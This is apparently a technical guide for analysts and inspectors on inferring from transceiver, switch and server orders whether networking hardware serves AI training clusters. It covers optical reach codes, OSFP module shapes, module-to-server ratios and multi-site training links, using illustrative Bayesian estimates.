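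Meta describes a network layer for Prometheus, a 1-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings, that can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. The lower figure equals 20,000 links at 800G, which would need 40,000 modules and more than 300 fiber pairs if every link were coherent. On the same assumption, the upper figure would need 120,000 modules, more than half of Cignal AI's world forecast for 2026. The true number of coherent modules could be much lower, since Meta may have counted both directions and may use FR and LR modules on some routes. Even so, Meta says that one connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

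A training run can span two sites with far less. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center near Chicago and then split equally between that site and one in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as 1,000 kilometers of fiber would require, so the route was probably much longer than the straight line.

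The software kept traffic between the sites low by combining the gradients from each site's GPUs into one set before the sites exchanged them. The sites sent these sets in pieces while the GPUs were still calculating, which hid most of the delay.

Nvidia didn't publish the capacity of the link, but a rough estimate is possible. At two bytes each, 340 billion gradients come to 680 gigabytes, which each site must send to the other at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that requires

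680 gigabytes / 10 seconds = 68 gigabytes per second, or 544 gigabits per second.

This is less than a single 800G link can carry. In practice the sites would need more, because they can't spread the exchange over the whole step and some software uses four bytes per gradient. Four links would probably be plenty, which need only eight coherent modules. The operator could also lease the capacity from a carrier and buy no coherent modules.

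*GeoPipe* (2025) does give the link capacity, for a much smaller test that trained language models on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers. The links totaled 3.2 terabits per second, equal to four 800G channels, over 120 kilometers. They ran through optical transport nodes, so an order for such equipment doesn't rule out AI training either.

Longer distances make training harder. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber maker Corning, reports that delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the useful work GPUs do. Nvidia's result suggests that good software can avoid most of the loss, at least with a few thousand GPUs. Both companies sell products for training over these distances.

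The largest developers already train models across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though their developers haven't disclosed the distances involved. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater AI data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In *Satya Nadella*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said that one training job could use both sites, though the company also plans to use them for inference and other work. A Microsoft executive said in the same interview that neighboring Atlanta sites would share a one-petabit network, but gave no figure for the link between Atlanta and Wisconsin.

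A search for 800G coherent modules might miss Microsoft's purchases. Cignal AI reports that the company is skipping that generation and waiting for 1600ZR, which is twice as fast. The OIF has now published the 1600ZR specification, according to Telecompaper's *OIF launches 1.6 Tbps coherent optical interface spec*. Fiber purchases could also be incomplete evidence, because Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that part of the network runs on fiber the company acquired years earlier.

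If an order is for coherent modules, the analyst can be highly confident that they aren't for a back-end network inside a single building. They could still be for training across several sites, and the eight modules in the estimate above would be a trivial order for any carrier. The analyst should therefore find out where the link ends. A link between two carrier exchanges has an innocent explanation, but one between two sites with large power supplies and no declared purpose deserves a closer look.

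A very large order for one route is more likely to be for AI. Cignal AI estimates that scale-across networks, which link AI clusters in different data centers, need 5 to 20 times the bandwidth of traditional interconnect. Nowell and Roberts say that engineers linking AI sites plan capacity by the number of fibers, while traditional transport engineers plan it by the number of wavelengths. Lightwave's *Scaling for AI requires new ways of thinking* (2026) discusses using multi-rail amplifiers, which boost several fiber pairs in one unit, in scale-across networks. A buyer who orders these amplifiers for a single route between two data centers is probably linking AI clusters.

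A cluster may span several buildings even if its order includes no coherent modules. Meta's FR and LR links join buildings up to 10 kilometers apart, and Nvidia counts anything over 500 meters as scale-across. Nvidia's scale-across networks use the same switches and network adapters as a cluster inside one hall, so the rest of the order might not show whether the cluster spans buildings.

### Short-range modules in AI and front-end networks

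For SR8, DR8 and FR4 modules, the analyst mainly has to tell a back-end network from a front-end one. SR8 used to help, because Nvidia used it widely in its AI clusters and probably few other buyers had so many 800G links under 50 meters. But Nvidia moved from SR8 to DR8 in mid-2024, according to the market researcher LightCounting, cited in Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. The change relieved a shortage of the small lasers used in multimode modules, but it also made Nvidia clusters harder to recognize, because DR8 suits any large data center.

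Nvidia still lists SR8 modules in its documentation, so a recent SR8 order could come from a smaller buyer or from someone extending an older cluster. SR8 will probably become rarer in new AI clusters. Nvidia's *Validated and Supported Cables and Modules* includes single-mode DR4 modules, which reach 500 meters, for 800G and 1.6T adapters. Nowell and Roberts say that the upcoming standard for 200-gigabit lanes covers only single-mode fiber and that work on a multimode version has just started.

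There is some reason to expect a larger share of short 800G links in a back-end network than in a front-end one, because the fast links in a back-end network begin at the server. In a front-end network, servers connect at 25 to 200 gigabits per second, and 800G appears mainly in the upper layers, where switches may be far apart.

Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes a 2x400G FR4 module with a 3-kilometer reach as the main choice for its newest switches in both back-end and front-end networks. Meta has since added a cheaper FR4 version for links up to 500 meters, which it considers suitable for most connections inside a data center. Reach is a weak clue here because buying either module would not show which of the two networks Meta was building.

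DR4 is a little more informative at Meta, which introduced 400G DR4 modules for the network adapters in its AI servers and 2x400G DR4 modules for the switches at the other end. A Meta order with matching quantities of both would very likely be for AI. The pairing is stronger evidence than the reach, though, because a 2x400G DR4 module is the same as a DR8 and, ordered alone, could be for almost any data center.

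Comparable information on the other three large cloud companies is scarce. Microsoft describes a two-layer Ethernet back-end network with 800G connections between GPUs, in a two-story building designed to keep cables short. That would suit DR8, but Microsoft doesn't name the modules or give reaches for its front-end network. Google and Amazon don't appear to have published the reaches they use in either network. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes Google's largest AI data centers as clustered in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. Google presumably needs some longer-range modules to connect them, but the module codes would look like those used on any large cloud campus.

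Some invented percentages show how little the code can contribute. Suppose that 70 percent of 800G modules in back-end networks are SR8 or DR8, compared with 50 percent in front-end networks, and that the rest are FR4. Suppose also that a module has a 75 percent chance of being for a back-end network before the analyst looks at its code, or odds of 3 to 1. An SR8 or DR8 code changes the odds to

3 × 70/50 = 4.2 to 1, or 81 percent.

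An FR4 code lowers the odds to 3 × 30/50 = 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64 percent. A larger order doesn't make this evidence much stronger, because a buyer usually chooses one reach for a whole layer of the network.

In some new AI clusters, the switch side of a link has no reach code because the optical parts are built into the switch, a design called co-packaged optics. In November 2026 the AI cloud company Lambda announced that it had used co-packaged optics to connect more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in Quebec. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the companies call it the first large-scale use of the technology for production AI work. An invoice for such a network would list the switches but no separate modules for their ports. Any pluggable modules would be at the server end.

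## Module shape: which machine a transceiver is made to plug into

After the reach code, an analyst can check a module's form factor, the standard size and shape that determines which machines it fits. Front-end and back-end switches often take identical modules, but the servers connected to them usually don't. Many AI servers take a flat-top 800G module that ordinary web servers don't use. If an invoice lists these together with the finned modules that go in switches, the order is probably for an AI back-end network or a similar supercomputer.

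### OSFP, QSFP-DD and QSFP112

Each port on a switch or network adapter is a metal cage with an electrical connector at the back. A module has to fit the cage to reach the connector. Most 400G and 800G modules use one of three formats. One of these, OSFP, comes in two versions.

| Form factor | Height × width | Speed | Power | Older modules that fit its ports | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
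| OSFP, finned | 13 × 22.6 mm | 800G | Up to 33 W | Finned OSFP | Air-cooled switches |
| OSFP, flat-top | 9.5 × 22.6 mm | 400G or 800G | Up to 33 W | Flat-top OSFP | Network adapters, some AI servers, liquid-cooled equipment |
| QSFP-DD | 8.5 × 18.4 mm | 800G | At least 25 W | Several generations of QSFP | Switches and routers |
| QSFP112 | 8.5 × 18.4 mm | 400G | Roughly 10 W in use | Several generations of QSFP | Network adapters |

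The power limits come from the two industry groups that maintain the formats. OSFP MSA's *Specification for OSFP OCTAL SMALL FORM FACTOR PLUGGABLE MODULES* (2025) also allows 42.9 watts at 1.6T. QSFP-DD MSA's *QSFP-DD/QSFP-DD800/QSFP-DD1600 Hardware Specification* (2024) allows at least 40 watts at 1.6T. The QSFP112 figure is a typical value.

QSFP-DD suits buyers who already own many older QSFP modules. According to Cisco, 800G QSFP-DD ports also accept 400G QSFP-DD modules and three older kinds of QSFP. A carrier or cloud company with thousands of 100G modules can therefore install a new switch and replace the modules gradually. A company building an AI cluster usually buys the whole network at once, so it gains little from this compatibility.

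OSFP gives up most of that compatibility for better cooling. The finned version has nearly twice the cross-section of a QSFP-DD module. Nvidia describes OSFP as the preferred format for AI and high-performance computing because it has more space for components, can dissipate more heat and leaves room for more channels. The OSFP MSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says an adapter could hold older 100G QSFP modules in an OSFP cage, but Nvidia doesn't sell one for its switches.

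These preferences are too loose to identify a buyer. Cisco lists data centers, high-performance computing, enterprises and carriers as markets for both its 800G OSFP and QSFP-DD modules. It also says its OSFP modules go into both front-end and back-end AI networks. Shape doesn't distinguish telecom buyers either, because Cisco (2025) sells 800G coherent modules in both formats.

Modules of different shapes can also work together if they follow the same optical standard. A cluster could have QSFP-DD modules in its switches and OSFP modules in its servers.

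### Finned and flat-top modules

A finned OSFP module has its own heat sink, a row of metal fins along the top that the switch's fans pull air through. Cisco's 800G module draws up to 17 watts, so a switch with 64 of them may have to remove more than a kilowatt of heat from the modules alone. *OSFP Finned and Flat Top*, from the hardware review site ServeTheHome, explains that built-in fins let the switch maker provide a standard airflow instead of designing a heat sink for each switch's cages.

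A flat-top module has no fins. The heat sink is part of the cage and presses down on the module, so engineers call the design a "riding heat sink", or RHS. A server maker can shape the heat sink to suit the server's space and airflow.

The finned and flat-top versions can have identical electronics and optics, but they are not interchangeable. A finned module is 3.5 millimeters too tall for a flat-top cage. A flat-top module is short enough to enter a finned cage, but it can't slide all the way in because the OSFP group moved the stop by 5.7 millimeters. A buyer with flat-top ports therefore needs flat-top modules or cables.

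For equipment with 100-gigabit lanes, Nvidia gives simple rules:

- Switches take finned 800G OSFP modules.
- DGX H100 and H200 servers, Nvidia's own eight-GPU machines, take flat-top 800G OSFP modules for their GPU links.
- ConnectX-7 network adapters take either flat-top 400G OSFP modules or QSFP112 modules, depending on the version.
- BlueField-3 adapters, which have their own processors and often handle storage and management traffic, take QSFP112 or older QSFP modules.

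The 800G modules in this list are "twin-port", meaning each has two 400G ports with separate fiber connectors, so two adapters in a server can share one module. Nvidia's *Linking DGXs, Switches, ConnectX-7 & ConnectX-8 Adapters, and BlueField-3 DPUs Overview* describes how the eight adapter chips in a DGX H100, one for each GPU, share four flat-top cages.

Other servers give each GPU its own adapter, and ServeTheHome notes that this often means one flat-top module per GPU. With ConnectX-7 adapters, those modules run at 400G, so a search for 800G alone would miss them.

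### Matching the two ends of a link

The mix of finned and flat-top modules in an order indicates what the links connect. With air-cooled switches, a link between two switches uses two finned modules, and a link between a switch and a server with flat-top ports uses one of each. Two flat-top modules could connect two servers directly or a server to a liquid-cooled switch.

Front-end networks connect servers to switches too, but at lower speeds. Many ordinary servers couldn't make full use of an 800G adapter anyway. An adapter exchanges data with the rest of the server through a slot of up to 16 lanes. In the PCIe 5 generation, each lane carries 32 gigabits per second, for a total of

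16 × 32 = 512 gigabits per second.

That is too slow for an 800G link. PCIe 6 doubles the rate to 1,024 gigabits per second, and Nvidia's 800G adapter, the ConnectX-8, uses it. A buyer would pay for both the adapter and the newer slot only if the server handled a very large amount of traffic, as servers with accelerators and some storage systems and scientific computers do.

Networks seldom use equal numbers of finned and flat-top modules. In a network with one layer of switches, each flat-top module at a server connects to one finned module at a switch. A second layer with as much capacity as the first adds one switch-to-switch link for every server link, with a finned module at each end. The ratio becomes 3 finned modules to 1 flat-top module, and a third layer of the same capacity makes it 5 to 1. These ratios assume that both kinds of module run at the same speed, and they would be lower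 in networks with less capacity in the upper layers.

An order of 3,000 finned and 1,000 flat-top modules looks like a complete two-layer accelerator network. If an order has 3,000 finned modules but only 20 flat-top ones, most of it is probably for something else, unless the buyer got the remaining flat-top modules separately.

### The module lists of two AI clusters

Cisco publishes a full parts list for clusters built from Nvidia GB300 racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Every GPU has its own 800G ConnectX-8 adapter for the accelerator network, and every tray has a BlueField-3 adapter with two 400G ports for storage and management. The smallest cluster listed has eight racks and 576 GPUs.

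| Module | Form factor | Number | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800G | Flat-top OSFP | 576 | GPU network adapters |
| 800G | Finned OSFP | 1,950 | 1,728 in accelerator-network switches, 222 in storage and management switches |
| 400G | QSFP112 | 288 | BlueField-3 adapters |
| 400G | QSFP-DD | 78 | Storage and management switches |
| 200G | QSFP | 100 | Storage and management servers |
| 100G | QSFP | 32 | Management links |

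The accelerator network has 3 finned modules for each flat-top one (1,728 to 576), as expected with two layers of switches. Cisco adds a third layer for the 9,216-GPU cluster, which raises the ratio to 5 to 1. At every size on the list, the number of flat-top modules equals the number of GPUs.

About 500 of the 720 modules in the storage and management network are QSFP types. The other 222 are the same finned 800G modules that the accelerator network uses. Of these, 176 are in four switches that connect to the BlueField-3 adapters. Each switch uses 44 twin-port modules to provide 88 ports at 400G.

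The storage and management network accounts for about 11 percent of the finned modules in this cluster and about 10 percent in one with 36,864 GPUs. If an analyst knows that the whole order is for an AI cluster, a finned 800G module very probably belongs to the accelerator network. This inference doesn't work for an order of unknown purpose, because someone who saw only the 222 finned modules and 288 QSFP112 modules could reasonably take them for part of a general cloud network.

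Module shape separates the networks less clearly in Nvidia's design for clusters of DGX B300 servers. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists flat-top twin-port OSFP modules for the GPU servers, as in Cisco's design. But for the management network, which also provides internet access and moves data, it lists 400G QSFP modules "or" finned 800G OSFP modules. The two are probably opposite ends of the same link, because Nvidia says the Spectrum-4 switches this network uses can't take QSFP112 modules. If so, finned 800G modules are a normal part of the management network.

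They might even be the only finned 800G modules in the cluster. The accelerator network uses Nvidia's Q3400 InfiniBand switches, which have 1.6T cages. These cages accept most older modules, but a new cluster would probably use 1.6T ones. An invoice might then list flat-top and finned 800G modules that belong to different networks, while the modules that the flat-top ones actually connect to would be listed under 1.6T.

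The optional Ethernet storage network uses 1.6T finned modules in its switches and 800G QSFP modules in its adapters. A high-speed module at the server end can therefore serve a storage network, though these adapters do not take flat-top OSFP modules. Nvidia's component list does not include module counts, so it is not possible to calculate shares like those for Cisco's design.

### Flat-top modules in switches, and AI servers without them

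Liquid cooling makes module shape a less reliable sign of whether a transceiver plugs into a switch or a server. A liquid-cooled switch may have no airflow for fins to use, and Nvidia lists the flat-top version for liquid-cooled systems. So an order of only flat-top modules could be mostly for links between switches. The OSFP standard also has cages for both finned and flat-top modules that leave room for a liquid-cooled plate, so a finned module doesn't prove that the switch is air-cooled.

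The distinction may weaken further at 1.6T. VIAVI's *Riding Heat Sink OSFP Modules Emerge as Form Factor of Choice* (2025) predicts that flat-top modules will start to dominate at that speed because power and cooling needs are growing. VIAVI has an interest in the prediction because it sells equipment for testing these modules, but Juniper's *Form Factors* already lists both versions at 1.6T. If switches widely adopt flat-top modules, a flat top will no longer indicate a server.

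Some AI clusters have no flat-top OSFP modules. AMD's Pollara 400 adapter has a QSFP112 port, and Nvidia sells a ConnectX-8 with two QSFP112 ports in place of one OSFP port. With either adapter, the accelerator network would use the same module shape as the storage and management network in Cisco's design. Cisco's cluster has one QSFP112 module for every two GPUs, while a dual-port ConnectX-8 on each GPU would require four times as many for the accelerator network alone.

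An order with no finned modules could still be for an AI network. Switches with co-packaged optics don't need finned modules, but the adapters they connect to still use OSFP or QSFP112 modules, according to Nvidia. An order for such a cluster could contain thousands of flat-top modules and no finned ones.

Short links may use copper cables with OSFP plugs, and an invoice might list one of these as "OSFP finned". Copper rarely works for the GPU links of a DGX H100, because too much of the signal is lost inside the server before it reaches the front panel, so those links nearly always need optical modules. But the buyer may receive the server-end modules with the servers, and a separate optics invoice would then show only the finned half.

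### With and without part numbers

A part number can show whether a module's top is finned or flat. Cisco's OSFP-800G-DR8 is finned, and the extra R in OSFPR-800G-DR8 marks the flat version. For other modules, the reader has to check the data sheet. Juniper's 740-191646 has a flat top, which is indicated by its listed form factor, OSFP800-RHS, but not by its part number. Nvidia's descriptions of single-port adapter modules omit the top because all of these modules are flat.

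The words "flat top" can also mislead. Some finned modules have a lid over the fins, and the OSFP standard labeled a drawing of this design "flat top" until April 2025, when the OSFP group changed the label to "closed top" to avoid confusion. "RHS" or a height of 9.5 millimeters is a more reliable sign.

When part numbers are available, flat-top 800G modules are much stronger evidence than a short reach code. Suppose that half of all orders for back-end networks include them in a plausible ratio to finned modules, compared with 2 percent of other orders. Suppose also that only 10 of 110 orders are for AI, as in the earlier example of a market with many small buyers. Finding both kinds of module changes the odds from 1 to 10 to

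(1/10) × (50/2) = 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent.

If flat-top 800G modules are absent, the chance falls from 9 percent to about 5. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry is probably real. Few ordinary buyers need these modules, whereas an AI buyer's invoice may lack them for several reasons. Conventional supercomputers may use the same adapters, so the analyst still has to consider those machines.

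An invoice that lists only "800G OSFP" makes an AI back-end network slightly more likely than one that lists "800G QSFP-DD", perhaps by about as much as a short reach code does. A shipment total usually doesn't help, because it seldom records the form factor, let alone the shape of the module's top. A tender that names the OSFP version of the ConnectX-8 implies flat-top modules even if it doesn't list any optics.

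Inspectors who can examine a module can identify its shape without a part number by measuring its height with calipers. A finned module is about 13 millimeters tall. The color of the pull tab doesn't indicate the shape, because under the OSFP standard it marks the module's reach.

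## Switches: port counts and the ratio of optics to servers

If an order contains only finned modules, their shape can't show whether they are for an AI back-end network or a cloud company's front-end network, but the switches and servers that go with them sometimes can. The number of modules per server is a much better clue than the number of ports on a switch, which is weak because both networks use the same switch models. A typical AI back-end network needs about four 800G modules per accelerator, or 32 for a server with eight accelerators, while an ordinary front-end network may need only one for every six servers.

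### How the two networks connect their servers

In a large cloud data center, a rack might hold 32 ordinary servers and one switch. Each server connects to the switch at 100 or 200 gigabits per second over a copper cable, so these links need no transceivers. Fiber starts with the links from the rack switch to the upper layers of the network.

A rack of 32 servers, each sending 200 gigabits per second, can send 6.4 terabits per second in total. Operators rarely buy that much uplink capacity, since the servers seldom all send at once. With 3:1 oversubscription, the uplinks can carry a third of the total, about 2.1 terabits per second, which fits on three 800G links. If every server sent data out of the rack at once, each would get about a third of its normal speed.

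Cloud companies also tend to upgrade front-end networks in stages. An operator might install 800G switches in the upper layers first and keep the old rack switches until it replaces the servers. Converge Digest (2025) quotes Sameh Boujelbene, a vice president at Dell'Oro Group, as saying that upgrades of existing networks had largely driven front-end switch sales for ordinary servers over the previous few years. Many front-end orders therefore include switches and optics but no servers.

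In a back-end network, each leaf switch, which connects to the servers, usually has as much capacity toward the next layer of switches as toward the servers. This non-blocking design lets all the accelerators send at full speed at the same time, as they do when they exchange gradients.

Even a non-blocking network can become congested. Switches traditionally send each transfer's packets along one path, so two large transfers may share a link while another link is idle. Ken Duda, chief technology officer of the American switch maker Arista Networks, says in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Arista Networks Inc Earnings Call* (2026) that both transfers then run at half speed. Newer AI networks avoid this by spreading each transfer over many paths and reassembling it at the receiver. The feature may not appear on an invoice, because Arista uses one operating system for all its switches.

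### How many accelerators a network can connect

The number of ports on a switch, called its radix, limits the size of a network. Suppose every switch has *k* ports of the same speed and the network is non-blocking, with two layers.

1. Each leaf switch uses half its ports, *k*/2, for accelerators and the other half for uplinks.
2. Each uplink goes to a different switch in the upper layer, called the spine, so there are *k*/2 spine switches.
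3. Each spine switch has one port for each leaf switch, so there can be *k* leaf switches.
4. The network can therefore connect *k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2 accelerators.

With 64-port switches, the limit is 64²/2 = 2,048 accelerators, which takes 64 leaf switches and 32 spine switches.

A larger network needs a third layer. The operator builds groups of *k*/2 leaf switches and *k*/2 middle switches. Each leaf still connects *k*/2 accelerators, so a group has *k*²/4. The middle switches use half their ports for the leaves and half for the top layer. Each top switch has one port for each group, which allows *k* groups and a total of

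*k* × *k*²/4 = *k*³/4 accelerators.

For 64-port switches that is 65,536 accelerators and 5,120 switches.

Nvidia's Q3400 InfiniBand switch has 144 ports at 800G, so two layers of these switches can connect 144²/2 = 10,368 accelerators. A cluster of that size built from 64-port switches would need a third layer. This layer would add one link per accelerator, and each link needs two modules, so the cluster would need 20,736 more modules. At $500 each, they would cost more than $10 million.

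Buyers can also mix switch sizes. Arista sells a large modular switch, the 7800, as a spine for AI clusters that would otherwise need another layer. AlphaStreet's *Arista Networks, Inc Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) quotes Jayshree Ullal, Arista's chief executive, as putting the newest version's capacity at 460 terabytes. The unit is presumably terabits per second, which would be about 575 ports at 800G. If each port connected to a different 64-port leaf switch with 32 accelerators, the two layers could connect about 18,400 accelerators.

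Splitting the ports raises the limit too. A switch with 64 ports at 800G can run with 128 ports at 400G, which gives 128²/2 = 8,192 connections in two layers. An accelerator with an 800G adapter uses two of these connections, so the network holds 4,096 accelerators. If the operator instead builds two separate networks, called planes, and connects each accelerator once to each, the limit is 8,192 accelerators.

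Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes a two-plane Ethernet network for 512 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,096 GPUs. The design doubles the number of servers that two layers of switches can connect. If a switch or module breaks, the affected GPUs continue at half their bandwidth and the training job doesn't crash.

Because of these options, an analyst can't calculate the size of the network from the radix alone. The number of switches is more useful because it sets an upper limit. In a two-layer non-blocking network, each accelerator uses three switch ports: one for its own link, and one at each end of a link between leaf and spine. A buyer with *N* switches of 64 ports can therefore connect at most 64*N*/3 accelerators at 800G.

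A real network may connect far fewer GPUs than its switches could support. A design that Cisco (2026) published in August connects 1,152 GPUs with 82 64-port switches, which could in theory connect 1,749. Each leaf switch serves the GPU in the same position in each of the 36 servers in two racks, an arrangement called a rail, and uses only 36 of its 64 module slots. An analyst who assumed that every slot was full would overestimate the number of modules in these switches by half.

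### Why the switch model often decides little

Cisco's design uses the same 64-port switch, the HF6100-64ED, in both the accelerator network and the front-end network. A parallel design from Cisco (2026) instead uses the N9000 line, which the company sells for front-end, back-end, storage and management networks. Nvidia likewise uses its 64-port SN5600D Ethernet switch for storage and management.

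Cloud front-end networks are getting the same switch chips as AI back-end networks. In Converge Digest, Dell'Oro Group forecasts that front-end networks will use chips with capacities of 51.2 and 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 64 and 128 ports at 800G. Arista's newest switch for AI back-end networks is also in the 100-terabit class. Larger port counts let both cloud and AI companies save money by avoiding another layer of switches.

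A switch with ports of different speeds is more informative. Cisco's HF6100-60L4D has 60 ports that run at up to 50 gigabits per second and four that run at 400. If the buyer uses the slow ports for servers and the fast ones for uplinks, the oversubscription is

(60 × 50) / (4 × 400) = 1.9 to 1.

A switch like this is far too slow to connect modern accelerators to one another. Cisco includes one in each of its AI clusters for management, so finding one doesn't rule out AI. An order for several hundred, about one per rack, would strongly suggest ordinary servers.

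InfiniBand switches are the clearest sign of a specialized cluster, because carriers and ordinary cloud front ends hardly use them. The cluster could be for science rather than AI, since many supercomputing laboratories still prefer InfiniBand, as Morgan notes. The switches may also serve only the storage network. In the 4,096-GPU design, Nvidia offers InfiniBand as one of two options for storage, while the GPUs communicate over Ethernet.

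Confusing the storage network with the back-end network could make a cluster look much smaller than it is. Nvidia requires more than 40 gigabytes per second (320 gigabits per second) of storage traffic for each server. The same server's eight GPUs have back-end links totaling 6,400 gigabits per second.

The absence of InfiniBand is weak evidence that a network isn't used for AI, and it is getting weaker. Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in early 2026. Ullal recalls that InfiniBand was the usual choice for back-end networks when Arista entered the market three years earlier. Arista sells Ethernet switches, so it benefits from this account, but Dell'Oro Group's figures support it.

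Deep-buffer routers are harder to interpret because they aren't used only for long links. Arista sells its deep-buffer 7800 for interconnect, for routing and as the spine of an AI cluster. It is also the company's main product for scale-across networks.

Scale-across makes up about 30 percent of Arista's 2026 revenue from scale-out and scale-across networks, according to 金融界's *Arista Networks(ANET.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's November earnings call. Arista expects AI revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2026 and $7 billion in 2027, with scale-across contributing at least a third in 2027. On those figures, scale-across sales would rise from about $1 billion to at least $2.3 billion.

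The modules ordered with a deep-buffer router are a better guide to its use than the router itself. If an order includes several hundred DR8 modules per router, the routers are probably spines inside a building. A few dozen coherent modules would suggest long links, and the analyst would then need to find out what is at the other end.

### Working out the ratio

The number of modules per server separates the two networks better than any switch model. Suppose that 2,048 accelerators each have an 800G link and that the network is non-blocking, with two layers and fiber throughout. There are 2,048 links from accelerators to leaf switches and another 2,048 from leaf to spine. Each link needs a module at both ends, so the total is

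(2,048 + 2,048) × 2 = 8,192 modules, or four per accelerator.

Now suppose that 2,048 ordinary servers connect to their rack switches at 200 gigabits per second over copper, and that the racks' uplinks have 3:1 oversubscription. The uplinks need

2,048 × 200 / 3 / 800 = 171 links, or 342 modules.

The AI network uses 24 times as many modules for the same number of connections. If each AI server has eight accelerators, the network uses 24 × 8 = 192 times as many modules per server.

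The totals vary considerably with the assumptions. Every AI server in this table has eight accelerators, and each row changes only the listed features of the two cases above.

| Network | Assumptions | 800G modules for 2,048 accelerators or ordinary servers | Modules per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI back-end | Third layer, as part of a larger cluster | 12,288 | 48 |
| AI back-end | As above: 800G, two layers, all fiber, non-blocking | 8,192 | 32 |
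| AI back-end | 2:1 oversubscription | 6,144 | 24 |
| AI back-end | 400G for each accelerator | 5,120 | 20 |
| AI back-end | Copper from accelerator to leaf | 4,096 | 16 |
| AI back-end | Copper and 2:1 oversubscription | 2,048 | 8 |
| Front-end | 400G fiber to each server, non-blocking | 3,072 | 1.5 |
| Front-end | Second layer of uplinks, non-blocking | 684 | 0.33 |
| Front-end | As above: 200G copper, 3:1, first uplinks only | 342 | 0.17 |
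| Front-end | 100G copper to each server | 172 | 0.08 |

The 400G back-end row assumes that each accelerator still has an 800G module and uses half of it. With 400G modules at the server end, the number of 800G modules would fall to 3,072, or 12 per server. The fastest front-end network in the table also needs 2,048 of the 400G modules, one in each server.

Modules per server distinguish AI back-end networks from front-end networks better than modules per connection. The AI network in the table with the fewest modules per accelerator has one, while the fastest front-end network has 1.5 per server. But each AI server contains eight accelerators, so that network has eight modules per server. The analyst therefore needs to know what kind of servers the buyer has, as well as how many.

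Small networks also need more modules than these averages suggest, because an operator can't install a fraction of a link. The 2,048 ordinary servers would fill 64 racks, each needing 2.67 uplinks. With three uplinks per rack the network would use 384 modules, and with four it would use 512, which is 50% more than the calculation gives but still far below 8,192.

Co-packaged optics would lower the AI ratio much more, to one pluggable module per accelerator. An analyst should check the switch models before relying on the ratio.

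### Checking the ratio against Cisco's designs

Cisco's August design gives separate module counts for the accelerator network and the front-end network. For 1,152 GPUs, the accelerator network in the recommended two-plane version has 1,152 modules in the servers, 1,152 in the leaf switch ports that connect to the servers, and 2,304 on links between switches, for a total of 4,608, or four per GPU. In the one-plane version, each GPU uses only one of its two 400G connections, and the total falls to 2,880, or 2.5 per GPU, as in the table above. Cisco's N9000 design has identical counts.

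These servers have four GPUs each, so the two-plane version needs 16 modules per server, not 32. The arithmetic matches Cisco's figures for a standard commercial design. Those figures don't show how often buyers follow that design, and a company that designs its own network may use fewer modules.

In the 576-GPU version, the cluster's front-end network has 480 of the 800G modules for 144 servers, or 3.3 per server, about 20 times the figure for ordinary servers on copper. The links from the GPU servers run over fiber at 400G, and the network is non-blocking at this size. The 480 modules make up 22 percent of the finned modules in the two-plane cluster, about twice the share in the other Cisco design described earlier.

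Cisco's front-end count for 1,152 GPUs seems to be wrong. Its table lists 956 modules of 800G, but the 12 switches in that network have only 768 slots. The text describes 2:1 oversubscription at this size, which would reduce the links between switches and bring the total down to 668, but the parts list also uses 956. An analyst who compares an invoice with a published design should therefore check that the modules fit in the switches.

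### From modules to servers

An inspector can also use the ratio to work out how many servers or accelerators to look for. Two thousand 800G modules could connect about 500 accelerators in a back-end network, or provide the first uplinks for about 12,000 ordinary servers. If the order also covers a second layer of uplinks, it would serve only about 6,000 ordinary servers.

Those two explanations imply buildings that differ greatly in size and power. Five hundred accelerators would fit in seven racks of 72 GPUs and draw about a megawatt in total, at 140 kilowatts per rack. Twelve thousand ordinary servers would fill several hundred racks and draw 6 megawatts, if each server draws 500 watts. A buyer who says the modules are for a cloud front end should be able to show the inspector thousands of servers.

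If a company upgrades the uplinks of a data center that already has 100,000 servers, it needs about 33,000 modules for two layers. A back-end network with more than 8,000 accelerators would use the same number. The company buys no servers during the upgrade, so dividing the modules by the servers on the invoice gives a meaningless result. The right divisor is the number of servers that the network will connect, whenever the company bought them.

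Such upgrades can be very large. Ullal said on the November call that one of Arista's biggest customers had concentrated on a front-end refresh in 2026. The customer accounts for more than 10 percent of Arista's revenue, which the company expects to reach about $13.3 billion this year. That implies total spending of more than $1.3 billion with Arista, though some of it was probably for other equipment.

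A missing server record causes the same problem for AI clusters, because the buyer may get the servers from another supplier or through a different company. A high ratio of modules to known servers is therefore a reason to look for more servers. It is good evidence of an AI cluster only after the inspector has ruled out an upgrade.

### AI demand in the front-end network

The main objection to this method is that AI is changing front-end networks too. According to IEEE ComSoc's summary of Dell'Oro Group's *Agentic AI and Inference to Supercharge Front-End Networks Growth* (2026), the firm expects AI to account for more than half of front-end growth, largely because of inference and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

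An agent may search a database, run a program and read the result before it calls the model again. Much of this work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Boujelbene says the traditional assumption of ten accelerators per CPU no longer holds everywhere, and that some installations are moving closer to one per CPU. The old figure presumably leaves out some of the CPUs inside AI servers, since Cisco's GB300 design already has one CPU for every two GPUs.

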